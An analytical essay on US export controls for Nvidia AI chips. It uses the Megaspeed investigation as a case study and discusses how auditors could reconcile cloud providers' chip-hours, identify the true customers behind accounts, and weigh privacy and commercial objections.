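Megaspeed's customers include Alibaba, which rents capacity at many of its sites in Southeast Asia. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, a Reuters story published by AsiaOne in December 2026, described internal documents that list US$13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls on China. Some of the transactions were with an Alibaba subsidiary.

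Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025. US investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records that May, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026), and Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the sales stopped in June. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed later imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because a customer that Nvidia refuses can still buy from server builders and resellers. To stop those sales too, Nvidia would have to tell the other sellers whom it had refused.

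Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law. It also says it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that the Commerce Department moved on 23 November 2026 to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains that the listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Anyone sending them goods under US export controls now needs a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. The official reason is a "significant risk" that the companies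 are or will become involved in diversion, but the rule does not say that any diversion took place.

### What the Megaspeed counts could settle

Comparing imports with the chips on site gave investigators a good reason to ask questions about a specific company and chip model, but it did not show where the missing chips were. Some might have been in boxes, at sites that Nvidia's staff had not visited, or with another company in Southeast Asia that bought them legally. Storage is a less convincing explanation for the Blackwells, because most had arrived more than six months earlier and a cloud company earns nothing from chips it isn't using.

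The estimates of how many chips were missing are inconsistent. The comparison with Nvidia's catalogue left about 50,000 unexplained. But more than half of the 136,000 chips, or at least 68,000, were Blackwells, so if visitors saw only a few thousand of them, the gap for that generation alone was probably over 60,000. The visits and the catalogue may have covered different sites or dates. With serial numbers, investigators could have merged the two lists and removed the duplicates.

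Nvidia's usual conflict of interest in checking its own customers was greater with Megaspeed. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive has admitted a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The new census has a similar weakness because Megaspeed is the law firm's client. It would be much more credible if BIS supplied the serial numbers from manufacturers' records, chose the sample, and verified the attestations itself.

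A landlord's records can provide another check. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres ended Megaspeed's contract at a site in Malaysia and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company, Zenplayer. If an eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts, that capacity could run at most about 55,000 chips. Unless Zenplayer took over the hardware, Megaspeed's chips had to leave the building when the contract ended, and a smuggler could easily divert some of them during a legitimate move.

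Locating every chip would not establish Alibaba's role. Thairath Online notes that US rules at the time permitted renting chips to Chinese companies for use outside China. Rentals to Alibaba could therefore have been lawful if Megaspeed bought the chips for its own business. But if it bought them on behalf of a Chinese company, it needed a licence, even if no chip left Malaysia. Only contracts, payments and messages can show which happened.

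The $13.3 billion in contracts is therefore important evidence, but the difference between that figure and the $4.6 billion of imports does not necessarily represent missing chips. Some contracts may cover orders that were never delivered, and a purchase and resale of the same chips may appear as two contracts.

Suspicion of physical diversion also remains. Bonifacic (2026), in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, connects Alice Huang with the site where reporters say the Gigabyte rack was located. Investigators therefore have to track both the chips and the customers, using different records for each.

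### Auditing a cloud provider

Avellar and Grunewald describe a "compute provisioning audit", which examines how much computing capacity a cloud company has supplied to each customer. They rate the method as novel, of medium effectiveness and relatively invasive. The 2024 reporting terms for validated data centres are a precedent for collecting some of this information.

The auditor can reconcile chip-hours much as a warehouse reconciles stock. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, so a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month.

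| Use | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A, a Malaysian bank | 3,600,000 | allocation log, bill and payment |
| Customer B, a start-up in Singapore | 2,160,000 | allocation log, bill and payment |
| The provider's own work | 360,000 | internal job records |
| Idle | 720,000 | power readings |
| Under repair | 72,000 | repair tickets |
| Unexplained | 288,000 | none |
| Total | 7,200,000 | inventory × 720 hours |

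The allocation log is the software's record of which customer had which chips and when. The unexplained time is equivalent to 400 chips running all month. A fault in the log may account for it, or the provider may have sold the time to a customer it doesn't want to name.

An auditor can also check the log against bills and payments, which appear in other companies' records. At $3 per chip-hour, customer B should have paid about $6.5 million for the month. If B's bank records show a much smaller payment, someone else may have paid, and the auditor should find out who. If a provider says the capacity was a free trial, it should be able to explain why the trial needed 3,000 chips.

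A dishonest provider could rent out chips and log them as idle. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server, draws 1.2 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle. If all 720,000 chip-hours logged as idle were busy, the site would have used 576,000 kilowatt-hours more than the log implies, or roughly 7 per cent of its total consumption. A meter should reveal that, but the extra power used by a secret rental of 50 chips would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in the load.

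Daily hashes of the log, like those suggested for the registry, would reveal later changes but not entries that were false when made. To test for false entries, an auditor could rent a few chips under another name and check whether the rental appears in the log.

Auditors would find it much harder to establish what a customer did with its chips than how many it had. A log entry for 2,000 chips doesn't show whether a Chinese customer used them to train a chatbot, which would need a licence, or to recommend shoes, which would not. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, but rate this check's effectiveness as low. ByteDance could pass it by declaring either use, since it develops both chatbots and recommender systems. Auditors would need program names, samples of the work or other evidence that customers may be reluctant to provide.

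### Finding the customer behind the account

An allocation log is useful only if the names in it identify who is using the chips. Customer B might be a real start-up, a subsidiary of a Chinese company or a shell that resells its capacity. The November rule covers indirect access and requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, so a provider can't rely on a Singapore address alone.

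According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters now check customers mostly by collecting documents to confirm that a customer isn't a front for a forbidden buyer. They recommend enhanced checks, in which software searches corporate filings for hidden owners, and audits to confirm that companies do these checks. They rate the effectiveness of both as medium, and note that checking a buyer before an export doesn't provide continuing supervision.

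Cloud companies can do better on this last point because they deal with their customers repeatedly. A provider can repeat the ownership check when a contract renews, a new company starts paying the bill or a customer suddenly asks for ten times as many chips. It can also end a forbidden customer's access the same day, whereas a seller cannot easily recover a chip from Shanghai. Renting is therefore easier to control than selling, provided the cloud company is honest.

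A customer can get around much of this by splitting its work among providers. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres. Each supplies about 11 million TPP, just below the threshold, but together they supply 111 million. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten competitors with separate networks don't fit that description, and none can see what the other nine supply.

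Splitting work across sites is less practical for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. It is easy when the customer runs a finished model, since any site can answer a user's question without exchanging data with the others. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may train at home and run their models overseas. If so, the work they send abroad will be the easiest kind to split.

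BIS could find these customers by having providers report rentals of, say, 100 chips or more, well below the threshold, along with each customer's ultimate parent. It could then add up each parent's rentals. Shell companies would still hide some of the total, but shared owners, payment accounts and staff would connect many of them.

IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a gentler approach, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. That would help a provider that notices something odd but worries about breaking a promise of confidentiality. It would do little about split rentals, because renting 700 chips to a customer who pays on time doesn't look suspicious.

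### Privacy and commercial objections

Customers pay cloud companies partly to keep their work secret. A competitor who saw a log of when an AI company began using 20,000 chips could infer that the company was training a new model, even without any of its data. But auditors can measure capacity using only the identity of the customer and its parent, the number and type of chips, and the hours. The provider could send BIS monthly totals and let an auditor inspect the detailed log on site, without taking a copy. These records are enough to check the threshold but not the recommender exemption, because a customer who claims it has to reveal something about what the chips are doing. A fair compromise would be to require that evidence only from customers who claim the exemption.

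Foreign providers may also object that local privacy law or their contracts prevent them from giving customer records to an American agency. New contracts can include the customer's consent to audits. For existing contracts, an auditor in the host country could inspect the records and report only whether the rentals are within the limits, though BIS would then have to trust that auditor.

The commercial objection is that providers will lose a lot of revenue as Chinese customers go elsewhere. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Some of the delayed business may return, because the rule is only weeks old and BIS decides licence applications case by case. But the cost is clearly not trivial, and it falls on honest providers as well as on those who knew they were helping customers avoid the controls.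 A fixed time limit for licence decisions would reduce that cost.

Nvidia has regarded renting chips to Chinese companies outside China as a way to maintain America's lead in AI, according to Thairath Online, while some officials and politicians consider it a loophole. Nvidia has a point about control, because a provider can see how many American chips Chinese companies use in Malaysia and cut off their access, which it can't do if they turn to Chinese chips. But that control is useful only if the provider knows who its customers are and is willing to stop serving them, so the argument supports audits at least as much as unrestricted renting.

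Restricting rentals could also make smuggling more profitable. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 5,000 chips in Johor may offer smugglers a higher premium. BIS should expect more attempts to smuggle chips after the February deadline and increase its inventory checks in Southeast Asia before then.
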